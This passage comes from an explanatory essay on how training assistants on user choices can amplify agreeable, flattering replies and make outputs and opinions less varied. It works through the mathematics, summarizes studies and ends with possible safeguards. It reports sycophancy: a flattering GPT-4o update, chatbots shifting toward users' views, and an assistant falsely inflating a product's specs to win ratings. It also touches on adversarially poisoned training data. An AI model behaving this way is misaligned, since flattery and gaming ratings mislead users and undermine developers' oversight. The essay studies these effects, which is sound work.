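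p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p(1.2 − 0.2p)

| Round | Agreeable replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

The share of agreeable replies, p, grows by 0.2p(1 − p) per round, so it grows fastest when agreeable and candid replies are equally common. This is the simplest case of the link between variance and reward, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 for agreeable replies and 0 for candid ones.

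Users' preferences stay the same throughout these rounds. They would still pick the candid reply 40% of the time if they saw one candid reply and one that wasn't, but by round 10 about 79% of pairs contain no candid reply. A company that looked only at what users picked could easily conclude that they had lost interest in candour.

The share of agreeable replies grows faster when users have more replies to choose from. If the mix starts even, one round raises that share to 55% when users choose between two replies, 57.5% with four, and 60% with a very large number.

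A weaker preference slows the growth in agreeable replies. In the Community Alignment dataset, people picked the more agreeable reply about 52% of the time when the two differed. At that rate, the share of agreeable replies would take about 52 rounds to reach 89%. Meta's AI characters went through 15 versions in a year. At that pace, 52 rounds would take about three and a half years, and a company is likely to change its methods several times before then.

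### Adding reference data

If half of each round's training data is reference data, split evenly between the two styles, the next share is

0.25 + 0.5 × p(1.2 − 0.2p)

The share stops changing when this equals p, which happens at p = √6.5 − 2, or about 55%. Smaller amounts of reference data also stop the takeover, but later:

| Reference data in each round | Agreeable replies in the long run |
|---|---|
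| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% |

To keep agreeable replies from taking over, the reference data has to stay the same while the model changes. If the other half of the data were unselected replies from the current model, agreeable replies would still take over, but about half as fast. Replies from an old model could serve as reference data, provided they always came from the same model. The long-run share of agreeable replies also depends on the mix of styles in the reference data. If 80% of the reference replies were agreeable, that share would be 83%, not 55%.

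Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of things, including airplanes, cats and ships. A program stood in for the users. When the program favoured airplanes, the generator collapsed towards making only airplanes over ten rounds. In another test, the program favoured pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. The mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of pictures than others. Users who like confident answers might similarly drive out some subjects or opinions without disliking them. When two-thirds of the training data was real pictures, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

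Users differ from one another and are not always consistent. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow for this by adding random variation to a score that all users share. They prove that if users choose between pairs and more than half of the data is reference data, the process settles at the same end state wherever it starts. With K options, the share of reference data must exceed (K − 1)/K, or 75% for four options. Whether the process always settles with less is an open question, but in the two-style example it settles with any amount of reference data.

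Zhao and colleagues also show that without reference data, a tiny shift in taste can completely change the outcome. In the two-style example, a 51% preference for agreeable replies eventually removes every candid one, while a 49% preference removes every agreeable one. If half the data is reference data split evenly between the two styles, the agreeable share settles at 50.5% with the 51% preference and 49.5% with the 49% preference.

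### When tastes follow the model

So far, users have kept the same tastes however much the model changed. In October 2026, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes drift towards whatever the model shows. In words, their two update rules are:

- The new model's outputs are a mixture of reference data and users' picks from the old model.
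- Users' new tastes are a mixture of their old tastes and the average features of the new model's outputs.

In symbols,

p_new(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_old(x) × H(x)

w_new = (1 − b) × w_old + b × φ_avg

Here p(x) is the probability of output x, η is the share of the training data that comes from users' picks, and H(x) measures how much more or less often users pick x than they would by chance. Both w and φ_avg are lists of numbers. w describes users' tastes, such as how much they like airplanes, and φ_avg describes the average features of the pictures, such as how many show airplanes. The rate b is how fast tastes change.

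An output scores highly if its features match users' tastes. A parameter, τ, sets how reliably users pick the higher-scoring output. When two styles have nothing in common, a user entirely devoted to one picks it 73% of the time if τ is 1 and 99.3% if τ is 5.

Without reference data, the loop can settle on any single output. Once the model produces only that output and users' tastes have come to match it, the loop changes neither. A model with ten possible outputs therefore has at least ten possible end states, and the starting point helps determine which one it reaches.

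For example, suppose users have no preference between agreeable and candid replies, but 60% of the replies they see are agreeable. Their tastes drift slightly towards agreeable replies, so they pick them more often. This raises the share of agreeable replies from the next model, which moves users' tastes further, until every reply is agreeable. If only 40% of replies had been agreeable at the start, the same users would have ended up with only candid ones.

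Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", but their proof covers only large leads. Even in the most favourable case, an output must already make up more than three-quarters of what the model produces, and users' tastes must be close to it. The argument that smaller leads also grow relies on special cases like this one and on experiments.

People might instead tire of the styles they see most, as some of the users who complained about GPT-4o in April 2025 may have. Their choices would then favour rarer styles and help preserve variety.

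### How much reference data is enough?

With enough reference data, the model and users' tastes settle at one end state, wherever they start. The proof requires

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). These two numbers limit how strongly a change in the model or in users' tastes can affect the next round. They are worst-case limits, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and they grow extremely fast as users become more decisive.

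The two-style example shows how cautious they are. Suppose users choose between pairs of replies, the reference data is evenly split between the two styles, and agreeable replies have a small lead, D, in both the model's output and users' tastes. Users' picks increase the lead to about D × (1 + τ/4). If reference data makes up a share s of the training data, the lead falls to about (1 − s) × D × (1 + τ/4). The lead shrinks each round if s is greater than τ/(4 + τ), and in this example that also rules out any other end state.

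| Decisiveness (τ) | Reference data the general proof requires | Reference data the two-style example needs |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | More than 83% | Almost none |
| 1 | More than 99.7% | More than 20% |
| 5 | All but about one example in 10 billion | More than 56% |

No company could build a useful training set that met the general requirement for decisive users, but failing to meet it doesn't mean one output will take over. With 10% reference data and a τ of 1, the two-style example has two stable end states, with either 87% agreeable replies or 87% candid ones, depending on where it starts.

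Reference data also guarantees a minimum share that doesn't depend on this proof. If 33% of the training data is reference data, and 24.3% of that shows frogs, then at least 8% of the training data shows frogs, whatever users pick. Wei and colleagues used this to protect four kinds of picture. When 33% of the training data was reference data, almost all of it showing those four kinds, each made up at least 8.4% of the output after 20 rounds. When 50% was reference data, spread evenly over all ten kinds, the four made up only 5.9% to 7.7% each.

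### What happened in small models

Most of the experiments used image generators and CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, the generator made 10,000 pictures per round, and a program with a τ of 5 picked 5,000 of them. Without reference data, a program initially set to favor only airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. A program initially set to favor only cats shifted the generator's output towards cats.

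With 20% reference data, airplanes still took over almost as much. With 50%, they levelled off at about half the pictures. With 90%, the mix stayed close to even whether the program had begun with airplanes or cats. Reference data therefore began to give useful protection at a share far below the one the proof requires.

The experiments provide less evidence about drifting tastes, because the main runs mostly tested fixed ones. In those runs b was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the program still had about 82% of its original preference (0.99^20). When Wei and colleagues raised b to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, because the program's tastes first moved towards the varied pictures it was shown. Adaptable users may therefore delay lock-in, even if they later reinforce it.

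The takeover was also much slower than the equations predict. With a τ of 5 and a very large number of pictures to choose from, airplanes should have passed 90% after a single round. The program kept half of the pictures each round, which may have limited how selective it could be, and the researchers trained the generator only briefly each round. With a τ of 1, the mix stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, although the equations predict a takeover there too.

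Wei and colleagues repeated the test with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using news articles on four subjects. When the program preferred sport and there was no reference data, sport made up more than 90% of the output by round 10. But even when GPT-2 trained only on an even mix of subjects, its own articles didn't match that mix. With 90% evenly mixed reference data, world news made up only about 12% of its output, about half its share of the reference data. The guaranteed minimum applies to the training data, and a real language model's output can fall below it.

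### Users who want different things

Users' preferences conflict when some want what others dislike, which is different from random variation around a shared score. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a process that alternates at random between two conflicting preferences, using one for a share q of the choices and the other for the rest. They prove that under certain conditions the model keeps producing both groups' favourites without any reference data.

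If each group strongly dislikes the other's favourites, the long-run mix is close to q and 1 − q. Falahati and colleagues show that this is also a kind of fair bargain. It maximizes

(first group's gain)^q × (second group's gain)^(1 − q)

where each group's gain is measured against getting only the other group's favourites.

The proof assumes that users choose from a very large number of outputs, and this assumption makes a big difference. In an earlier example, 62 people in 100 picked the flattering reply 95% of the time, while the other 38 picked the candid reply 95% of the time. If these people's picks became the next model's training data, the result would depend on how many replies each person saw:

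| Replies to choose from | Flattering replies in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 75% |
| A very large number | 63% |

Users who want candour can nearly always find a candid reply among many options, even when such replies are rare, but if they are shown only two, both are usually flattering. Developers often collect preferences in pairs, and in this example that leaves only the flattering replies the majority prefers.

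The proof also requires that outputs that are nobody's favourite become less common in every round. A warm but honest reply might please both groups enough to break this condition. In a test with points on a plane, the model kept producing both groups' favourites when those favourites were far apart, but converged on a compromise when they were close together.

Minority preferences fared worse in image generation than the theory suggests. When Falahati and colleagues gave two preferences equal weight on CIFAR-10, the output had about as much variety as an even mix of three kinds of picture. When one preference had only 30% of the weight, the output had barely more variety than a single kind, although the theory suggests that the minority's favourite should have kept roughly 30% of the pictures.

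A test with a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was more encouraging. Over 30 rounds, the researchers selected its replies for helpfulness, for safety, or for each half the time. Selecting for only one quality made the other worse. Alternating kept both competitive and preserved more varied wording. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when the researchers selected for only one quality.

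Some users might pick bad outputs on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to sabotage a rival's training data. The average reward still rises if the saboteurs' choices are positively correlated with genuine users' tastes, but it may fall or fluctuate if the correlation is negative. In that case, adding real data doesn't guarantee a recovery.

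The same mathematics applies to honest users with unusual tastes. In the two-style example, suppose that 20% of users pick the candid reply 90% of the time, while the rest still prefer agreeable replies by 60 to 40. The overall chance of picking the agreeable reply is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

so the drift stops. A determined minority can cancel out a mild majority, or reverse its effect if the minority is a little larger. The same would be true of a minority that loves flattery among users who mildly prefer candour.

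Companies' models can also learn from one another's outputs. When they do, selecting more strongly for users' preferences doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to those preferences, according to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026). Indirect effects through other models can outweigh the direct effect of selections by a company's own users.

### How well do the assumptions fit real assistants?

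The basic theory assumes a fixed set of possible outputs, so selection can make an existing kind of reply more or less common but can't create a new one. Real training can produce new kinds of reply. For example, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to users who had just arrived. The theory may therefore underestimate how strange a model could become, because it leaves out shortcuts that aren't in the original set of outputs.

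Most of these models also assume that only users' choices determine which outputs are kept. OpenAI and Meta combine users' reactions with rewards for other qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. Repeated selection then favours whichever reply has the higher total score, candid or flattering, and even a small lead can grow until almost all replies are of that kind. In the invented example of OpenAI's thumbs signal, the ranking of the two replies flipped at a weight of one third, so weights just below and just above that could eventually produce one model that is mostly candid and another that is mostly flattering.

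Companies may also use users' picks for only a small part of their training data. The loop's strength then depends as much on where the rest comes from as on what users like. In the two-style example, if 5% of the training data is users' picks and the other 95% is reference data split evenly between the styles, the agreeable share never rises above about 50.3%. If the other 95% is unselected replies from the current model, the share still heads towards 100%, but takes about 200 rounds to reach 89%.

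Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, add a company that selects outputs before users do. If the company and its users have exactly the same favourites, variety disappears fastest. If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have none in common, the company's favourites survive, and users' choices only decide which of those remain. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can do all three of the following:

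- keep the favourites that only one side likes
- give both sides equal influence
- reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model

The company's advantage depends on how the paper models the two selections. If every training example had to pass both, and each selection was made from a very large pool of outputs, the outputs with the highest sum of the two sides' scores would be kept, regardless of who chose first.

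Unlike the company in that model, real developers revise their decisions. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, and Meta set a limit on win rates after its V12 characters disappointed users. Going back to an earlier version undoes the rounds since then, and changing the reward can reverse the drift.

But developers can intervene only if they notice the change. If users prefer agreeable replies 52% of the time, the agreeable share never rises by more than one percentage point in a round. Developers who compare each version only with the one before could easily miss this, even as the share climbs from 50% to 89% over 52 versions. Comparing the latest version with the original model would show the full 39-point rise.

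## Do styles and opinions converge across users?

Suppose the kayak user has a colleague who also thought about quitting but decided to stay. A flattering assistant tells the kayak user that leaving is brave and the colleague that staying is wise. Such flattery should keep people's opinions different, which seems at odds with the fear that the same assistants will make everyone alike.

Both can happen because the flatterer changes its opinion to suit each user but keeps the same manner. On a scale from 0 to 10, its two replies might score 9 and 1 for how strongly they support quitting, but both might score 9 for how warmly they praise the user.

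But an assistant can only echo a user's opinion if it knows what that opinion is. If a third colleague asks whether people should leave secure jobs and gives no hint of her own view, the assistant gives its default answer. The same model can therefore tailor its opinions to users who reveal theirs and give everyone else the same answer.

### When a model can't take the other side

Training can also make a model too one-sided to flatter every user. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For six such divides, they trained three models towards one side, then towards the other.

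When the researchers fine-tuned the models on example answers, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at taking the other side when told to. When they failed, they usually could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Less often, they recognized the matching answer but did not give it. Further training on recognizing the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default side mostly unchanged.

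If users' choices pushed a model this strongly towards the majority's opinion, it would become worse at telling the minority what they wanted to hear, so homogenization would limit flattery. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on a one-sided signal, whereas companies train for many goals at once.

### How alike are models' replies?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chats and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. Software turned each reply into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar pairs of vectors were. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

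When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated requests as a reference, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8.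 Models do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how often they would make it when given the same prompt. The researchers collected human answers to three prompts but decided not to use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

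### Where the variety goes

Models lose much of their variety after pretraining. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B with the finished assistant. Each answered 200 questions ten times. When the ten answers to each question were grouped by shared wording, the pretrained version's answers formed 9.3 groups on average, and the assistant's formed 3.6.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, across 15 tasks to find out which stage of training removes the variety. The table gives the variety of meaning in the two versions' replies as a share of the pretrained model's.

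| | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 38% | 62% |
| After training on preferences | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Fine-tuning on reasoning from just two other models immediately removed most of the Think version's variety. The developers trained this fine-tuned model further on examples from a broader set of sources to make the Instruct version, and some of the variety returned. Preference training then removed much of what had returned. The effect of preference training therefore depended on how much variety remained. A GPT model judged some of the preference pairs, so this isn't a direct test of how users' choices would affect variety.

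Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. But story writing has no wrong answers, and there the Think version's wording became more varied while its meaning became less varied. An AI judge still preferred its stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the sameness begins in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed the format of a metaphor, but none dealt with the five test topics. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the topics. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model compared time to a river in 48% of responses. It took five to seven copies of the example to change the model's answer.

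If Fortier and colleagues are right, users' choices would mostly strengthen tendencies that a model already has. People may also prefer the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour replies to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when other replies are just as correct.

Reinforcement learning could turn people's slight preference for the familiar into a strong tendency in the model, as it could with their preference for praise in the kayak example. Suppose a model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a thief 40% of the time, and that people shown both pick the river 55% of the time. With the same light penalty (a β of 0.1), the model would choose the river about 92% of the time after training.

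### Writing with the same assistant

People who use the same assistant can also start to write alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could get one opening idea from GPT-4, others up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

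Raters scored stories by writers who could get one AI idea 5% higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and stories by those who could get five 8% higher. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories in both AI groups were also more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among stories written without AI. Offering five ideas instead of one did little to restore the variety. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories less varied overall.

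How much users converge depends on which part of the work they hand over to AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and had AI help only with the explanation. The table shows how similar each group's metaphors were to the group's average, so a lower number means more variety.

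| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When AI supplied the ideas, the metaphors became more alike, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had brought was no longer detectable. When AI only helped people explain their own ideas, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI. But once the researchers included the explanations, this group's work was also more alike than that of people who had worked alone, so the writers had kept their own ideas but lost some of their own ways of expressing them.

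Having AI do the whole task probably reduces variety further. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as essays by GPT-4. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI help also moved writers towards opinions the model favoured, and moved culturally distinctive writing towards styles more common in the model's output.

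### Opinions after a conversation

Talking with a model doesn't seem to make people's political opinions converge. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and chatbots, and the rest discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

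The standard deviation of people's opinions rose by about 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale, which was not significantly different from the change among people who had talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. Both the standard deviation and the partisan gap had shrunk in earlier events where citizens discussed the same kinds of proposals with one another and with experts.

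The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions. A shared influence can move the average opinion without bringing people closer together. If everyone becomes one point more favourable to a carbon tax, people remain as far apart as before. Opinions converge only if people at one end move more than those at the other, or if the two ends move towards each other. Conlon and Schwardmann found something like this with advice, which brought people's decisions closer together even when it was flattering, though most of those decisions were not political.

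In a long argument, the model may change more than the person. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people and told GPT-4o to argue against each participant's view on a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants debated with a standard chatbot, and others with one that had been given their background and opinions. A control group instead read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

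| | Average change in people's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating with either chatbot didn't change people's opinions significantly more than reading a statement did. The chatbots' stated opinions, however, moved towards the participants', and the gap between them shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7 on a five-point scale. The personalized chatbot's opinions moved slightly further. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

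The chatbots' instructions had placed them on the opposite side from the user, so they had more room to move than an ordinary assistant would. Still, people on both sides of a question kept their opinions while their chatbots moved closer to agreeing with them, which is what one would expect from sycophancy.

A chatbot's agreeable manner may also carry over into people's conversations with one another. In an experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who had talked with a chatbot that reinforced their views then expressed more agreement with a human partner. Chatbots that opposed people's views changed their opinions more.

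### The lock-in hypothesis

Conversations that barely change anyone's opinion could still matter if models learn from millions of them and pass what they learn back to users. Qiu and colleagues argue that people and models can reinforce each other's beliefs in this way until a false belief is very hard to dislodge. They support this with a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real chats.

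In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users each take repeated noisy measurements to estimate the same unknown number. The users also see the AI's estimate and how confident it is, and the AI sees theirs. Users discount the AI's confidence by a factor λ₂, and the AI discounts each user's by a factor λ₁.

Suppose the AI's confidence rises by one unit. Each user's confidence then rises by λ₂ units. The AI treats this as new evidence from every user and adds it up, so its own confidence rises again by

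(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last, and old evidence gains weight faster than new measurements can correct it, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users and both factors at 0.11, the number is 1.21 and the group settles on a wrong answer. Lowering both factors to 0.09 reduces the number to 0.81, so the echoes fade and the group eventually finds the right answer.

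Having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet only if the AI adds up their confidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the number would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many users there were. The proof also doesn't show that the error would be large, because any estimate other than the exact truth counts as wrong.

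For the simulations, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano play 100 people whose differing opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included population decline and the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, presented as an expert, read all 100 opinions and gave everyone a combined view. The simulated people then updated their opinions according to how much their instructions told them to trust the expert.

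On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulated people began divided over Ginsburg, for instance, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging a divided group's opinions should give something closer to the middle, so the drift to one end may reflect how GPT-4.1 nano summarizes opinions or responds to them. Real people might behave differently. The simulated people also received no new evidence, and nobody retrained the model.

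### What the WildChat logs can show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations using WildChat, a public collection of chats from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models. They analysed about 840,000 conversations from one year, during which the site switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that if the loop exists, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up after each switch.

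They extracted millions of concepts from the chats and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure uses the size of the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the only such branch is the whole tree. If every pair shared a branch with a thousandth of the concepts, in a tree of a million, it would be

(log 1,000,000 − log 1,000) / log 1,000,000 = 0.5

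The researchers focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The results around the switches fit the hypothesis better, because the trend in variety turned significantly downwards after each of the three switches they could test.

Other measures gave weaker support. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one pointed upwards. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two of these results were significant.

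It is unclear whether OpenAI trained any of the later models on these chats. The website used OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the chats may not have been used for training, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as the chats resemble what people generally write to GPT models.

That argument deals with only part of the problem. Besides having newer data from people, a new version may, among other differences, refuse different requests or be better at certain tasks, and either could change what people write to it. A sudden change in users' writing after a switch is therefore evidence that models influence their users, but not that users' earlier messages influenced the models. To test that, researchers would have to check whether each new version's replies had moved towards what users had been saying before, but the main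 tests measure only what users wrote.

Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence, partly because their method cannot always separate the effect of an update from other changes over time. People may also use a chatbot for a narrower range of subjects without holding a narrower range of beliefs.

### The older case of recommender systems

Before chat assistants were common, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt studied a similar loop in recommender systems in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user picked one item based on their own taste and how high the system had ranked it, and then the simulation added ten new items.

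The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained a recommender once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal system's level and then returned to it. When they retrained it at every step on users' past choices, the overlap kept growing, but the recommendations served users no better. The worst-served users tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

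This happens because the system treats choices it has influenced as if they reflected only users' tastes. If it puts a film at the top of the list and people watch it, their choice looks like evidence that the film belonged there. A company makes a similar mistake if its assistant mostly writes agreeable replies and the company takes users' approval as evidence that nobody wants candour.

Two other differences should make convergence less likely in assistants than in the simulation. The simulated users could only choose from what existed, while a person using an assistant can ask for a blunter answer. Companies also train assistants for accuracy and safety, not just on what users choose.

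A recommender receives a steady supply of new items from other people, whereas an assistant writes its own replies. If the assistant stops writing candid replies, nobody else adds them unless the company brings in outside data. Qiu and colleagues note that even for real recommender systems, reviews of research on echo chambers have not reached a definite conclusion.

### Can personalization bring variety back?

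Giving a model a persona can make its replies more varied in some respects. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, sometimes telling them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the persona, an estimate of the number of independent directions in which replies varied rose from 44 to 120. Among replies that a model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The persona clearly changed how the replies were expressed, but it may have added few new ideas.

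Personas based on real people don't reproduce the variety of those people either. Dong and Yakura gave three models each participant's age, education, first language and other details, then set the models the same writing tasks. Every collection of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human one, including those by people who had taken their ideas from AI. The best model reached about 75% of the variety of people working alone. The simulated metaphors became more varied when the simulated non-native speakers wrote in their own languages before translating, but they were still less varied than people's.

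Training can widen the range more directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied and others too uniform, and that fine-tuning can move either kind towards a chosen level of variety. The broader examples used to train Olmo 3's Instruct version also widened the range, but preference training then reversed much of that effect.

Dierking and colleagues propose setting the mix of opinions in advance. A developer decides how often each view should appear in answers to a neutral question, then trains the model to earn as much reward as it can while staying close to that mix. If the model matches the mix exactly, then

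probability of a reply = chosen share of its view × probability of that reply among replies with the same view

The reward still determines which replies are most likely within each view, but it can no longer make one view displace the others. For the question about secure jobs, a developer might choose a mix of 60% of replies in favour of staying and 40% in favour of leaving. If slightly more users liked the replies in favour of staying, ordinary training could raise their share to nearly 100%, while this method would keep it close to 60%. In the researchers' experiments, the method raised the reward on one cultural divide while moving the model's default opinions on another closer to the chosen mix.

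The method controls the mix of views across many replies, so someone who asks the question once may still get a one-sided reply, and someone who states her own view first may still get a reply that repeats it.

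## Which safeguards could break the loop?

Dierking and colleagues' method sets the mix of opinions during training, but a company could also interrupt the loop earlier or later by changing what it records, which records it keeps, how much weight those records get in training, or which models it releases. The loop depends on every step, so fully blocking one would be enough to stop it. Most of the available remedies only weaken a step, though, and one that removes a verbal tic may do little about flattery.

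### Consent and labels

Opt-outs give people control over their own chats, but they can make the remaining data less representative. Suppose 30% of ChatGPT users choose the Candid style, and half of them opt out of training, compared with 10% of everyone else. Candid users would then supply only 19% of the chats available for training. OpenAI can count how many users choose each style without reading their chats, so it could correct for this by giving Candid users' ratings 1.8 times the weight of other users' ratings. The correction would be incomplete if the Candid users who opt out are also the most critical ones.

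Developers could also label each chat with its persona, its warmth setting and whether memory was on. They could then train the model to be warm only when the label shows a warm setting, or exclude chats with non-default settings from the data used to train the shared default. For excluding chats, a yes-or-no label for memory would be enough, so the company wouldn't need to keep the memory's contents.

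In the goblin case, leaving out Nerdy replies would have discarded 2.5% of a random sample of ChatGPT's replies and two-thirds of its goblin mentions. The other third would have stayed because reinforcement learning had already made goblins more common in ordinary replies. Leaving out chats that used memory could discard much more data. If 80% of chats used it, the remaining 20% would come mainly from people who had turned memory off, who may be unusually private or sceptical.

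Labels alone probably wouldn't contain flattery either. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' tests, an instruction attached to the training examples stopped flattery from spreading only after the researchers also added clean examples.

### Showing people styles they didn't choose

A company could give warm replies to a small random sample of default users, because it can't learn what default users think of warmth from the ratings of people who asked for it. In the earlier example, default users approved of 70% of neutral replies but would have approved of only 60% of warm ones. With about 350 rated replies of each kind, the company would detect a gap that size roughly four times in five. If people rate one reply in 100, it would need to send about 35,000 replies of each kind, which is very few for a product with millions of users.

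A company can also use random testing to check whether users still want a disappearing style. In the two-style example, users' tastes never changed, but they soon had few candid replies to pick. If the company always showed a small random group of users one reply in each style, it would see that 40% of them still preferred the candid one.

When annotators compared two versions of Meta's AI characters in a live chat, Nie and colleagues randomly chose which of the two replies would continue the conversation, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. This kept the more popular version from writing most of the conversation and influencing every later comparison with its style.

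Random assignment separates what people like from what they happen to see, but people can still prefer a worse response. In OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred the flattering April 2025 update to the existing model. Random assignment also gives some people a style they didn't want. A breezy reply is harmless when someone asks about pasta, but it might not be when they ask about a diagnosis. A company could limit the experiment to volunteers, as OpenAI proposed in May 2025 with an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases, but volunteers may be keener on the product than other users.

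### Asking again once the outcome is known

Flattery gets good ratings partly because people rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delaying the ratings. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, using another language model to play the shopper. In ordinary training, the simulated shopper compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the alternative, it compared them only after deciding what to buy and then learning whether the product met its needs.

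The difference matters because an assistant can change what a shopper expects from a product but not the product itself. If it falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the immediate rating goes up and the later one goes down. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so even a somewhat inaccurate simulation wouldn't reward exaggeration.

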